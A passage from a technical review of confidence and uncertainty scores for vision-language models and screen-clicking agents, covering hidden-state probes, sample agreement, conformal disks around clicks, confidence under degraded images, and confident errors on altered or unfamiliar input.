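| Hidden states | Hidden states, labelled clicks | 0 | 0.76–0.89 | – |
| Agreement among samples | Replies (token probabilities for some scores) | 5 | 0.51–0.82 | 0.51–0.78 |
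| Hybrid | Replies (token probabilities for some scores) | 5 | 0.70–0.87 | 0.51–0.80 |
| Changed image or wording | Replies | 3 | 0.57–0.77 | 0.48–0.88 |
| Asking the model | Replies (token probabilities for P(True)) | 0 or 1 | 0.52–0.72 | 0.52–0.97 |

A hidden-state method performed best in 13 of the 16 open-weight settings. The choice of method matters, though, because when all five hidden-state methods are averaged, including the plain Mahalanobis distance, the family ranks first in only one setting. The two probes scored within 0.02 of each other in 15 settings, so using a neural network instead of a weighted sum made little difference.

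The probes also had labelled clicks from the same benchmark to learn from, which most other scores did not. POINTS-GUI-G got only about 11 of the roughly 254 clicks in its ScreenSpot-v2 calibration set wrong, yet both probes reached 0.84. In a separate run with half as many labelled clicks, about six of them wrong, SAPLMA still reached 0.85. A probe seems unlikely to learn much about misreading from six errors, so it may partly be learning which tasks are hard. For instance, models miss icons far more often than text, so a probe that only recognised requests for icons would already rank clicks fairly well.

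That would be useful on similar tasks, but it might fail on new ones. Kumar and colleagues fitted and tested each probe on the same dataset and left transfer to another dataset for later work. The weighted entropy of the digits needs no labels, and its results on ScreenSpot-Pro (0.79 to 0.90) are similar to those of SAPLMA (0.88 to 0.89). The two studies used different agents, so it is not clear which score is better. Argus did not include a score based only on the coordinate digits.

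The confidence intervals in Argus, like those of Ferdous, can fail to reflect how few errors a score is based on. For the better probe on POINTS-GUI-G and ScreenSpot-v2, the 95% interval is 0.839 to 0.848, although the model made only about 57 errors on the whole dataset. Kumar and colleagues computed this interval by resampling the results from 50 splits of the same clicks.

One of the weakest results came from Qwen2.5-VL-72B on ScreenSpot-Pro, where eight scores that rely on the five samples all fell to between 0.50 and 0.51. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to model size, but a technical problem with the samples seems more likely. On ScreenSpot-v2 and OSWorld-G, self-consistency worked better for the 72B model than for the 7B one, and on ScreenSpot-Pro, clicks from reworded instructions and altered screenshots still gave 0.71 and 0.74 for the 72B model. Without this setting, the range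 for agreement among samples would start at 0.61.

Asking the model to judge its own click worked worst. When the models stated their confidence as a number, the average AUROC was 0.54 for the two specialists and 0.60 for the two Qwen models. On ScreenSpot-Pro, Li and colleagues found that confidence ratings from 1 to 10 performed below chance for all three of their agents. The AUROC of P(True) varied more, from 0.44 for EvoCUA to 0.76 for MAI-UI. In the Stata example, P(True) was 0.98 for both the right click and the wrong one.

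Combining scores sometimes helps. When Kumar and colleagues averaged pairs of scores after putting them on a common scale, the average beat the best single score in 19 of 64 cases on open-weight models and 10 of 36 on API-only ones.

### Does the best score stay the best?

Kumar and colleagues tested whether a developer could choose a score based on someone else's results. They ranked the scores in each setting and compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.705 over the 120 pairs of open-weight settings. It averaged 0.79 for the same model on different datasets and 0.69 for different models on the same dataset.

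These figures somewhat overstate how useful the rankings are. A score that fails everywhere, like the plain Mahalanobis distance, makes the rankings more similar but doesn't help anyone choose among the good scores. The list also contains two pairs of scores with identical results. And a stable ranking means only that the same type of probe tends to do well when the developer trains a new one for each setting.

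The rankings of scores did not carry over to the API-only models. The average correlation between Qwen2.5-VL-72B and the three API-only models on the same datasets was 0.08, with individual values from −0.76 to 0.88. This comparison used a shorter list of eight scores, but that does not explain the drop, because the open-weight models' rankings of the same eight scores still correlated at 0.62. Rankings also correlated weakly across the API-only settings, with an average of 0.13. Anyone who builds on an API-only model therefore has to test the scores on labelled clicks from that model.

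The best signal also varied with the vendor. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of samples near the original click was best on three of the four datasets, but with AUROCs of only 0.62 to 0.73. For GPT-5.4, that share and stated confidence were each best on two datasets, with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.80. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest AUROCs overall, mostly from stated confidence.

### Disks around the click

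An AUROC does not show how far away the right target might be. For this, Kumar and colleagues draw a disk around each click and choose its size so that, in about 90% of cases, it contains the centre of the target. In the simplest version, all disks have the same radius. They measure the distance $R_i$ from click to target centre for every click in the calibration set and take the distance that 90% of the clicks do not exceed:

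$$\hat r = \text{Quantile}_{0.9}\bigl(\{R_i\}\bigr)$$

Conformal prediction uses the errors on a calibration set to decide how large a region must be to contain the correct target 90% of the time. This rate holds on average over all clicks if new tasks resemble the calibration tasks.

On ScreenSpot-Pro, the disks for the open-weight models had radii between 833 and 1,547 pixels. Even the smallest would cover about a quarter of a 4K screen. The disks are this large because the models often miss. POINTS-GUI-G, the most accurate of the four, hits 58% of the targets, so a disk that succeeds 90% of the time also has to reach about three quarters of the targets the model missed.

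A confidence score can make the disks more useful by enlarging them for doubtful clicks and shrinking them for confident ones. This cut the average radius from 743 to 481 pixels for POINTS-GUI-G on OSWorld-G, and from 1,469 to 1,076 pixels for UI-TARS on ScreenSpot-Pro. Kumar and colleagues report reductions of up to 60% when the score is well calibrated, but the four examples they give range from 20% to 35%. Coverage can also fall below the intended 90%. For Gemini on ScreenSpot-Pro, even the fixed-size disks contained the target's centre in 88.4% of cases.

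On ScreenSpot-v2 the radius was 132 to 269 pixels, which still covers both baskets and probably "Pay now". The disks there partly reflect the size of the targets. POINTS-GUI-G hits 95.5% of the targets, so in more than half of the 10% of cases where the disk leaves out the target's centre, the click must still have hit the target. Those clicks landed on a wide button or text field, far from its middle. For deciding whether to click, the distance to the target's nearest edge would be a better measure than the distance to its centre.

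### The strange case of Gemini

The highest AUROC in Argus is 0.966, for the confidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro stated with its clicks on ScreenSpot-v2. If the figure is right, this confidence separated correct clicks from wrong ones almost perfectly. But Gemini's accuracy on this dataset was a suspiciously low 44.7%, and it would be odd for a model that perceives the screen so poorly to be so good at detecting its own errors.

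Kumar and colleagues checked the distribution of the scores, which they express as risk, so that 1 means no confidence at all. The 273 clicks they scored fall into two groups:

| Group | Clicks | Average risk | Right clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 125 | 0.059 | 95.2% |
| High risk | 148 | 1.000 | 2.0% |

They conclude that the signal is genuine, but the table shows only that the groups differ, not what kind of error the second group contains. The percentages amount to six wrong clicks in the first group and three right ones in the second. A flag that recorded only each click's group would have an AUROC of 0.968. So the whole result comes from the split into two groups, and the exact confidence Gemini stated adds no visible improvement.

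The split may come from missing confidence values. An appendix on the vendors' output formats reports that Gemini left out the required confidence in about half of its replies, and that the software recorded a missing value in those cases. The second group makes up 54% of the clicks, and its average risk is exactly 1.000. If a later step turned missing values into the highest risk, this group would consist mostly of replies without a stated confidence. Kumar and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, and their description neither confirms it nor rules it out.

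Nearly all of those clicks were wrong, which also needs explaining. A reply that breaks one part of the requested format may well break another. Kumar and colleagues asked for positions as fractions between 0 and 1, but in about 10% of its clicks Gemini mixed a fraction with a number on a scale up to 1,000. Their software rejected those replies, which may account for most of the 27 tasks missing from the planned 300. Other format errors could have gone unnoticed. Google Cloud's *Bounding box detection* documentation shows that Gemini gives the vertical position before the horizontal one when it marks an object. If Gemini swapped the two fractions in a click, the software would accept it, but the click would almost always miss. Accuracy of 2% fits a systematic error like this better than poor perception.

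Tests of related models also suggest format problems. *PointerBench* (Sacco, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) asked for positions in pixels, but Gemini 3.7 Flash mostly answered on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Converting the numbers raised its score from 3.1% to 78.1%. *POINTS-GUI-G* (2026) lists Gemini 3 Pro at 72.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, while its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores 31.3% in Argus. Cropping tools could explain some of that gap, since Argus allows only a single look. GPT-5.4 scores 36.7% under the same rule but 85.4% when it can crop and zoom repeatedly.

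Some results fit this explanation less well. Altering the screenshots also detected Gemini's errors on ScreenSpot-v2 well, with an AUROC of 0.875, while rewording the instructions was near chance at 0.516. On UI-Vision, where Gemini's accuracy was almost the same, the confidence stated with the click reached only 0.636. If missing confidence explains the high score on ScreenSpot-v2, it must have been a good sign of a wrong click there and a poor one on UI-Vision. Repeating the analysis on only the stored replies that state a confidence could settle the matter, by showing whether those values still rank right clicks above wrong ones.

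If the errors are mostly format errors, the signal is still useful, because an agent should not carry out a malformed click. But a program can check the format directly, without asking the model how confident it is. The result would also not show whether Gemini can detect when it has mistaken one icon for another.

The same doubt affects the comparison between open-weight and API-only models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 hit only 45.2% of the targets on ScreenSpot-v2 in Argus, but 78.8% in the part of the test by Sacco and colleagues that covers 100 professional applications. Kumar and colleagues noticed that Sonnet sometimes wrote pixels instead of fractions and reduced this to about 1% of replies, so that problem can't explain the low figure. But if many of the API-only models' errors come from the output format and most of the open-weight models' errors come from misreading, the scores for the two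 groups have been detecting different kinds of error. A correlation near zero would then be unsurprising, and it would not show that good signals of misreading differ between the two groups.

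## Does stated confidence fall when the image gets worse?

If a confidence score reflects how well the model can read an image, it should fall when the image gets blurrier or darker. Researchers test this by degrading images in steps and recording accuracy and confidence at each step. In most of these tests, the model's stated confidence falls much less than its accuracy. Token probabilities are usually better than stated confidence at identifying wrong answers, but they can fail too. Nearly all the evidence comes from questions about photographs, so it applies more directly to robots and phone cameras than to screenshots.

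### Early tests on commercial models

The first tests used photographs that were hard but not degraded. In *Overconfidence is Key*, Groot and Valdenegro-Toro (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4V and Google's Gemini Pro Vision about 39 privately taken photographs of Japan and had them state their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100%. Both models were right about half the time, but GPT-4V's average confidence was 63% and Gemini's was 88%. Shown a photograph of five octopuses, GPT-4V counted one and Gemini counted two, both with 100% confidence.

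*Know What You do not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) added Claude 3 Opus and degraded the images with random noise, defocus blur or JPEG compression, each at five strengths. It used 36 easy questions from a standard dataset and 29 of the hard questions about Japan. As the images got worse, accuracy fell faster than stated confidence. On the hard questions, the calibration error rose clearly for all three models under all three kinds of degradation. On the easy questions, it rose steeply only for Claude and Gemini under noise, while blur and compression made little difference.

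Stated confidence sometimes fell when the image got worse. When heavy blur led Claude to place a bridge in Kyoto at Lake Como in Italy, its confidence was 60%, lower than for any clearer version of the photograph. But GPT-4V stated 95% confidence both when it correctly reported a tag on a sheep's ear and when it found "nothing unusual" on a noisier copy.

GPT-4V refused to answer more often than the other two models when images were blurred, and it had the lowest calibration error. Borszukovszki and colleagues conclude that refusals can improve calibration. Part of this effect is arithmetic, because they excluded refusals from both accuracy and average confidence. A model that declines the images it would have misread will look better calibrated on the rest, even if its stated confidence is no more informative. Refusals are still useful because they prevent wrong answers. The models refused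 less readily when images were noisy, and they sometimes failed to recognise the noise as damage, in some cases mistaking a noisy photograph for a pointillist painting.

### Two small models, six kinds of damage

Borszukovszki and colleagues had no access to token probabilities, so they could not check whether the damage was reflected in the models' internals. Ferdous made this check on two open models of about 2 billion parameters, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM. Both answered four-option multiple-choice questions about the same 100 food photographs. Ferdous applied JPEG compression, motion blur, low light, glare, rotation and resampling (shrinking the image and enlarging it again), each at three strengths. Including the clean photographs, there were 19 conditions and 3,800 answers.

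Qwen's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. Its mean token probability ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC over 0.9 in 14 of the 17 conditions where the model made any errors. However, nine of those 17 values rest on only one or two errors. The other eight conditions give a more reliable comparison:

| Damage | Accuracy | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
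|---|---|---|---|
| Medium glare | 93% | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Severe glare | 87% | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe compression | 95% | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Severe motion blur | 93% | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Medium resampling | 95% | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Severe resampling | 92% | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Medium low light | 92% | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe low light | 22% | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Token probability did better than stated confidence in seven of the eight comparisons. Stated confidence was little or no better than chance under resampling, the closest match to software shrinking a screenshot. But a plate of food is much easier to recognize after shrinking than a 23-pixel icon is, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence about accuracy on screens.

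When Ferdous tried three prompts on five photographs each, only one of SmolVLM's 15 replies contained a usable confidence number. SmolVLM's token probabilities were also a weaker signal than Qwen's, with AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.96 and only four of 19 above 0.9.

Severe low light, which left 15% of the original brightness and added noise, was the worst case for both models. Qwen's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below the 25% that guessing would give. Its stated confidence fell by only 0.03 and its mean token probability by 0.06. SmolVLM's accuracy fell from 97% to 42%, while its mean token probability fell from 0.94 to 0.84.

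Ferdous treats the low AUROCs on dark images as a failure of error detection. But if a model is guessing, its right answers are lucky, and no score could separate them from the wrong ones. The more serious failure is that Qwen's stated confidence was 0.87, when a guess among four options is right only about 25% of the time. Ferdous therefore recommends checking image quality before the photograph reaches the model, which for darkness could be as simple as measuring average brightness.

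### Why temperature scaling made it worse

Borszukovszki and colleagues suggested temperature scaling as a possible cure for overconfidence, and Ferdous tried it on Qwen's stated confidence. For a single confidence $c$ and a temperature $T$, the usual version adjusts the odds of being right:

$$\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \left(\frac{c}{1-c}\right)^{1/T}$$

Ferdous fitted $T$ on clean photographs, where the model was right 99% of the time but its stated confidence was only about 0.90. Correcting this underconfidence gave $T = 0.5$, which squares the odds. A confidence of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1, which become 81 to 1, or about 0.99. The calibration error on clean photographs fell from 0.090 to 0.002.

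In severe low light, the same adjustment raised confidence from 0.87 to 0.98 while accuracy stayed at 22%, so the calibration error rose from 0.650 to 0.756. The error also rose in four other conditions, all with accuracy of 93% or less.

Fitting $T$ on dark photographs instead would not solve the problem. A high temperature moves 0.87 towards 0.5 but never below it, so the confidence would remain far above 22%, and confidence on the clean photographs would be much too low. Like any recalibration, temperature scaling cannot separate cases that start with nearly the same score.

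### How far to trust these results

Ferdous measured Qwen's stated confidence with only one dataset and one prompt. The prompt's worked example gave the answer "pizza" with a confidence of 85, which may have drawn the model towards numbers in the high 80s. Ferdous acknowledges that the prompt may be partly responsible for the constant confidence. Two alternative prompts produced no usable confidence values in five tries each, so the study cannot show how much the wording matters. The multiple-choice format also gave the models no way to decline.

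The collapse in low light needs particular caution because Ferdous did not reproduce it in a second study, dated one day later. That study used the same full-precision Qwen model, food photographs from the same source and the same reduction in brightness, but accuracy was 60% rather than 22%. Ferdous does not explain the difference. The second study accepted correct answers that ignored the requested format, but this model followed the format in 99% of its replies, so scoring probably accounts for only part of the gap. The amount of added noise may also have differed, since neither paper specifies it. In both studies, severe darkness still harmed performance the most.

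### Does the gap narrow in larger models?

The second study covered 5,700 answers from three versions of Qwen2-VL. Two of them used 4-bit quantization, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits so that it needs less memory. The table gives averages over the same 19 conditions:

| Version | Accuracy | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, full precision | 90.4% | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
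| 2B, 4-bit | 88.8% | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| 7B, 4-bit | 93.5% | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.29 |

Ferdous compares the 4-bit models and concludes that the gap widens with size, from 0.19 at 2B to 0.29 at 7B. But quantization had badly damaged the 2B model's token probabilities, which made its gap look small. At full precision, the 2B model's gap is 0.39, wider than the 4-bit 7B model's. The 4-bit 2B model also stated a usable confidence in only 64% of its replies, so the AUROC for its stated confidence covers only that selected group. A fair test of size would need a full-precision 7B model, which Ferdous did not run.

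The 7B model's stated confidence was still poor, with an AUROC of 0.60 or less in eight of the 19 conditions, including all three levels of low light.

The model's token probabilities did fall when the photographs were degraded. Ferdous chose a threshold that let the model answer 90% of the clean photographs, then applied it to the degraded ones. In severe low light the model answered only 39%, and none of those answers was wrong. With so few answers, the true error rate could still be as high as about 7%. The 4-bit 2B model did worse under the same procedure. In severe glare it answered 65% of the photographs and was wrong on 12% of the full set.

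In other models, token probability isn't always the better signal. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two signals in seven models on ordinary images. On MMBench, a general test, token probability had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.46 to 0.78 for stated confidence. For GPT-4o, the figures were 0.91 and 0.70. On MMMU-Pro, a set of hard questions from many academic subjects, stated confidence had the higher AUROC for at least four of the five open models. The gap was largest for InternVL2.5-4B, with 0.32 for token probability and 0.78 for stated confidence.

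The scoring may explain some of that reversal. Dang and colleagues recorded a confidence of 50 whenever a model gave none. If those replies were also wrong more often, the substituted values would make stated confidence look more informative than it was, as missing values may have done for Gemini on ScreenSpot-v2.

Token probability can also be as constant as Qwen's stated 0.9. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a value of about 0.999 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B throughout VQAv2, a common set of questions about photographs. This value is an average over the whole reply, so it may mostly measure how fluent the wording was.

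Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-UQBench*, tested nine models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, partly on photographs taken by blind people, which contain real rather than simulated blur, bad lighting and obstructions. Disagreement among sampled answers separated poor photographs from clear ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.85 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.81 for Gemini. This is a different task from separating right answers from wrong ones. When Wang and colleagues edited clear images, changes in the uncertainty scores were only weakly related to the new errors. They also found that some scores that seemed to work may have depended largely on answer length.

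*Modality Fault Lines* (2026) asked models to label their confidence low, medium or high. When text, video and audio were all damaged, the average calibration error of four models rose from 5.8 to 10.5 percentage points, and the share of wrong answers labelled "high" rose from 17% to 32%. Because the three were damaged together, it is unclear how much of either increase came from the video.

*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) replaced content instead of degrading it. A clip of a barking dog might come with the sound of a bell and a text about a guitar. Across ten models, confidence based on token probabilities stayed between about 60% and 100% even when all three sources were replaced with unrelated content, so clear but contradictory evidence didn't reliably lower internal confidence either.

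None of these studies measures how the stated confidence of a leading 2026 model changes as an image gets worse. Such models may do better, since stated confidence was GPT-5.4's best signal on two of the four datasets that Kumar and colleagues used. But those screenshots were undamaged, so the result doesn't show whether stated confidence would fall if they became blurry.

### Why the two signals differ

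Ferdous attributes a model's stated confidence to a pattern learned from text. The model can write "90" because similar replies usually contain that number, whereas its token probabilities come directly from the computation that produced the answer. Borszukovszki and colleagues suggest that the pattern comes from training on human feedback, which may reward answers that sound sure.

Studies of text-only models give some evidence that later training raises stated confidence. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) recorded average stated confidence of roughly 45% to 67% for base models, which have not had this training. The instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B averaged about 88%, close to the figure for Qwen2-VL in the food study.

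Miao and Ungar attribute the problem to the model's failure to use information it already has. They trained a linear probe on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B, and its output correlated at 0.80 with how often the model answered a question correctly. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state. The two probes used nearly perpendicular directions in the hidden state (cosine similarity below 0.04). When Miao and Ungar used the first probe's output to adjust the model's stated confidence, the calibration error fell by a factor of four to seven.

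The near-zero cosine is weaker evidence than it seems. Numbers in a hidden state are often correlated, so two probes can use perpendicular directions and still make similar predictions. The successful adjustment is stronger evidence because it shows that the model contained information about its accuracy that its stated confidence did not reflect.

They also found that the directions for confidence and accuracy were weakly aligned, with a cosine of up to 0.26, when the model rated its confidence without solving the problem. When it did both in one reply, the directions became opposed, with a cosine reaching −0.63. Ferdous always asked for the answer and the confidence in one reply, so this effect could have made stated confidence look worse than it would have if requested separately.

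Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, argue that stated confidence is more than a habit. Also working on text, they found a representation of confidence in Gemma 3 27B at the line break just after the answer, before the model had to state a number. When they copied the hidden state at that line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The representation also predicted differences in stated confidence that token probabilities could not explain.

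On this account, token probability reflects how strongly the model favoured the words it wrote, while stated confidence reflects a separate assessment of how well the answer fits the question. That assessment can be real and still be inaccurate, so the finding is compatible with Miao and Ungar's. The account might also explain the results with dark photographs. "Ramen" is a sensible answer to a question about food whether or not the noodles are visible, so stated confidence could stay high if the assessment is based mainly on the words. Kumaran and colleagues did not test images, so this is only a possibility.

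The method of comparison can also contribute. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that, for language models, which signal is better can depend on how researchers measure it, even when the answers are identical. In the food study, tied scores probably pulled the AUROC of stated confidence towards 0.5, whereas token probabilities rarely tie.

A fairly simple experiment could help separate these explanations. Researchers could show a model the same degraded photographs, let it answer, and then ask for its confidence in a separate request, using several prompts that contain no example number. If confidence fell as the light got dimmer, the original way of asking would be the main cause. If it stayed near 0.9, the habit or the assessment would be the more likely cause.

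## Which misreadings come with high confidence?

A threshold can stop a wrong click only if the click has a low confidence score. Many wrong clicks have high scores, particularly when the image breaks a pattern that was common in training, such as a photograph of a dog with five legs. The model then tends to give the usual answer, even if the image is sharp and well lit. Scores also become less reliable on input that differs from the data a developer tested them on.

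### Why several scores fail together

In the two-baskets example, a model that can't make out the arrow relies on where save icons usually are. If 95% of shopping sites put the save icon on the left, the model will choose the left icon with about 0.95 confidence, which is perfectly calibrated over many sites. But the site in the example has the icons the other way round, so the model empties the basket with the same 0.95 confidence. A confidence threshold high enough to block that click would also block 19 correct clicks for every wrong one.

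Other scores do no better. Five more sampled clicks will usually agree, with all five landing on the left icon 77% of the time. Stated confidence will probably be high too, because the answer sounds sensible. All these scores use only the model's output, which would be the same on a site with the usual order. In *From Seeing to Reporting*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) similarly prove that outputs alone cannot certify which of several reports about an image is more accurate, because two different scenes can produce the same outputs.

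In studies of text-only models, confident errors often repeat. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), 68% of the confident errors of instruction-tuned models came back with the same invented entity when the researchers drew ten new samples. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 for base models and only 0.51 after instruction tuning. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) describes earlier work in which semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 for questions on which all 15 samples gave the same wrong answer, against 0.88 for errors on which the samples disagreed. The low value is largely due to the definition of entropy, which is 0 when every sample agrees, so such an error can at best tie with a right answer.

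### Familiar objects with one change

In the example, the model had lost the evidence and could only guess. Models also give the expected answer when the evidence is clearly visible. For *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) made 1,392 test images, most of them showing something familiar with a change, such as a puma with a fifth leg or an Adidas-like logo with a fourth stripe. They tested five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. All five answered every question about the unaltered objects correctly. Their accuracy averaged 17% on the test images and 2% on animals with an extra leg. About 76% of all answers were the expected ones.

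Later studies found the same pattern in newer models. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, tested 16 models on 554 pairs of ordinary and altered images, with small counts that people get right 97.5% of the time even on the altered images. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) covers several domains:

| Study | Model and task | Right, ordinary images | Right, altered images | Expected answer, altered images |
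|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues | Average of 5 models | 100% | 17% | 76% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Average of 16 models | 92% | 50% | 39% |
| *Seeing What Is Actually There* | GPT-5, counting | 93% | 15% | 85% |
| *Seeing What Is Actually There* | GPT-5, medical | 61% | 32% | 66% |
| *Seeing What Is Actually There* | GPT-5, industrial | 73% | 85% | 15% |

The rise from 17% to 50% doesn't measure progress, because the images and questions differ. The effect also depends on the subject, since GPT-5 did better on the altered versions of the industrial images. High accuracy on ordinary images is weak evidence of high accuracy on altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, had the highest accuracy of the 16 models on ordinary images, 96.9%, but only 47.5% on altered ones. Alzahrani and colleagues turned reasoning off for these scores and did not test GPT-6 Astra or Claude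 Mythos 5.

Models overlooked missing parts more often than added ones. They gave the usual count for 64% to 67% of the images with something removed, compared with 22% to 36% of those with something added. If this carries over to screens, an agent may be more likely to report a tick that is missing from a checkbox than to overlook an extra one.

The information seems to reach the model, and the failure probably comes later, in the language part. Probes that Vo and colleagues trained on the output of vision encoders predicted leg counts with 95% accuracy. Alzahrani and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B's attention to the relevant region was 35% higher when it answered correctly. But artificially raising attention there improved accuracy by only 3.3 points, even with the best of 12 settings for each model, so lack of attention explains little of the failure.

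Simple remedies also made little difference. A warning that some images were altered added 4.3 points, and reasoning added 3.8 points in the four open models that Alzahrani and colleagues tried. Vo and colleagues found that asking models to double-check barely helped. Removing the background worked better, raising accuracy from 17% to 38%, but an agent would first have to know which part of the image to keep.

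The evidence on confidence is less direct. Vo and colleagues infer overconfidence from the behaviour of o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, which could crop and zoom but used its tools on only 30% of the questions. Repeating the experiments five times changed mean accuracy by less than one percentage point. Individual answers may still have varied, but only 2% of answers about the extra legs were right, so a few more samples would rarely include the right count.

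*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) combines confidence with a measure of how little an answer changes when part of the image changes. Three separately trained models were all confident, wrong and insensitive to the image on 11 questions from three benchmarks. In the examples shown, they also gave the same wrong answer. The number is small partly because a question counted only if all three models failed on it in this way.

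### Lookalike icons and ordinary images

On screens, a wrong click usually lands on something that could plausibly be the target. *ConClick* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the misses among 161,640 clicks by ten open models. On each of five datasets, 74% to 88% of the misses hit another element instead of the background, whereas random clicks would have hit one 23% to 39% of the time. In 55% to 79% of the tasks that at least two models missed, several models clicked the same wrong element. Several of the ten models derive from the same Qwen models, which probably raises this share.

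*ConClick*'s error counts do not measure the models' confidence, but repeated clicks give some indication of it for a stronger model. Shi and colleagues called GPT-6.1 twice and treated disagreement between the two clicks as a warning. This caught only 17% of its misses, because the two clicks agreed on the rest.

Expectation can also change what a model reads. *VisualOverload* (2025), a test on very dense scenes, notes that models often correct unusual spellings, for example reading "accidunt" as "accident". An agent that does this could confuse two files whose names differ by one misspelled letter, even when both names are large enough to read easily.

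Ordinary video questions also produce confident errors. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) asked Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 multiple-choice questions. The model answered 296 and got about 70 wrong, about 17 of them with a stated confidence of 0.9 or more. A confidence threshold of 0.9 would let through about a quarter of the errors and block about a quarter of the correct answers.

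The scores are partly reliable on ordinary images. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models and found that agreement among ten samples correlated with correctness at 0.43. They found no measurable relation between correctness and how sharply the model's attention focused on one part of the image.

Probes on hidden states did best, with an AUROC above 0.95 for two of the three models on questions about whether an object was present. Those questions often name an object that would suit the scene but isn't there. A probe may therefore detect some answers that fit the scene but are wrong, even when the output gives no sign of the error. However, Mann and colleagues trained and tested these probes on the same benchmark.

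### What changes on unfamiliar input

A model can be less accurate on unfamiliar input than on familiar input at the same level of confidence. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) showed this in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* with a text model trained on questions about Wikipedia passages. When the model gave its answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on familiar questions but 45% of the time on questions from other datasets.

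This kind of distribution shift makes probability a less reliable way to rank answers when familiar and unfamiliar questions arrive together. On unfamiliar questions, answers with a probability of 0.7 were right less than 70% of the time. A threshold of 0.65 would accept those answers and reject familiar ones at 0.6, which were more reliable. Kamath and colleagues found that the model's probabilities worked well when the questions were all familiar or all unfamiliar, but less well when the two were mixed, as they are in real use.

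To address this, they trained a small classifier to predict whether the model was right. It used the model's five highest probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer, and its training examples included questions from a second unfamiliar dataset. On a half-and-half mixture, the classifier let the model answer 56% of the questions at 80% accuracy, compared with 48% using the raw probabilities. A perfect ranking of the answers by correctness would have let it answer 75% at the same accuracy.

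Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers*, trained a similar classifier, called a selector, for questions about images. A model has partly memorised its own training examples, so its errors on them are a poor guide to which new questions will be hard. The team therefore split the data into ten parts and trained ten peer models, each on nine of the parts. Each peer then answered the questions in the part it hadn't seen. The selector learned from the peers' successes and failures, and afterwards decided when the main model should answer.

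They tested this on a familiar set of questions with 10% from AdVQA, a set that people wrote to trip up such models. The table shows how many questions each system could answer at 1% risk:

| Source of the confidence score | OFA-Large | CLIP-ViL |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own probabilities | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Selector trained on the model's own errors | 22.7% | 3.0% |
| Selector trained on peers' errors | 25.4% | 15.2% |

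For OFA-Large, most of the gain came from having a selector at all. Peer training mattered much more for CLIP-ViL, which had memorised more of its training data. Every method got worse as the share of unfamiliar questions grew. When two thirds of the questions were unfamiliar, models with the peer-trained selector could answer only about 10% of the questions at 5% risk, while models relying on their own probabilities could answer under 2%.

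These percentages use the best threshold for the test data, which a developer wouldn't know in advance. Dancette and colleagues therefore also chose thresholds on familiar data and computed Effective Reliability with a penalty of 100. When 10% of the questions were unfamiliar, relying on OFA-Large's own probabilities scored below zero, which is worse than never answering, while the peer-trained selector stayed above zero.

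AdVQA uses the same kind of photographs as the familiar set, so the shift is mainly in the questions. The results don't show how well a selector would work with a new camera or a redesigned program.

### Less evidence, similar confidence

Ortiz reduced the visual evidence by cutting each video from as many as 18 frames to six. The median stated confidence stayed at 0.9, and the mean fell by only 3%. Ortiz concludes that confidence does not track the available evidence.

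That conclusion seems too strong for stated confidence. The error rate rose only from 23.6% to 27.4%, because many questions remained answerable, and mean confidence fell by nearly as much (from 0.83 to 0.80). At a threshold of 0.71, the model answered 54% of the questions instead of 64%, and the risk stayed at about 9%. Even in Ortiz's own example of failure, where Gemini saw six frames and misread how one dog was holding another down, its confidence dropped from 1.00 to 0.70, just below the threshold for answering.

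Token probabilities changed less. When the model saw only the first half of each video, accuracy fell by about five percentage points, while the mean probability of the chosen answer fell by one point. The most harmful shift may therefore be one that removes the decisive evidence but leaves plenty of other material that makes an answer look plausible.

### Checks from outside the answer

Image-quality checks like the one Ferdous recommends for dark photographs could also cover blur, missing video frames and screenshots that software has shrunk too far. But a sharp photograph of a five-legged dog passes all these checks. A strict check can also block usable images. When Ortiz compressed the video frames heavily, the error rate rose by only 0.6 points.

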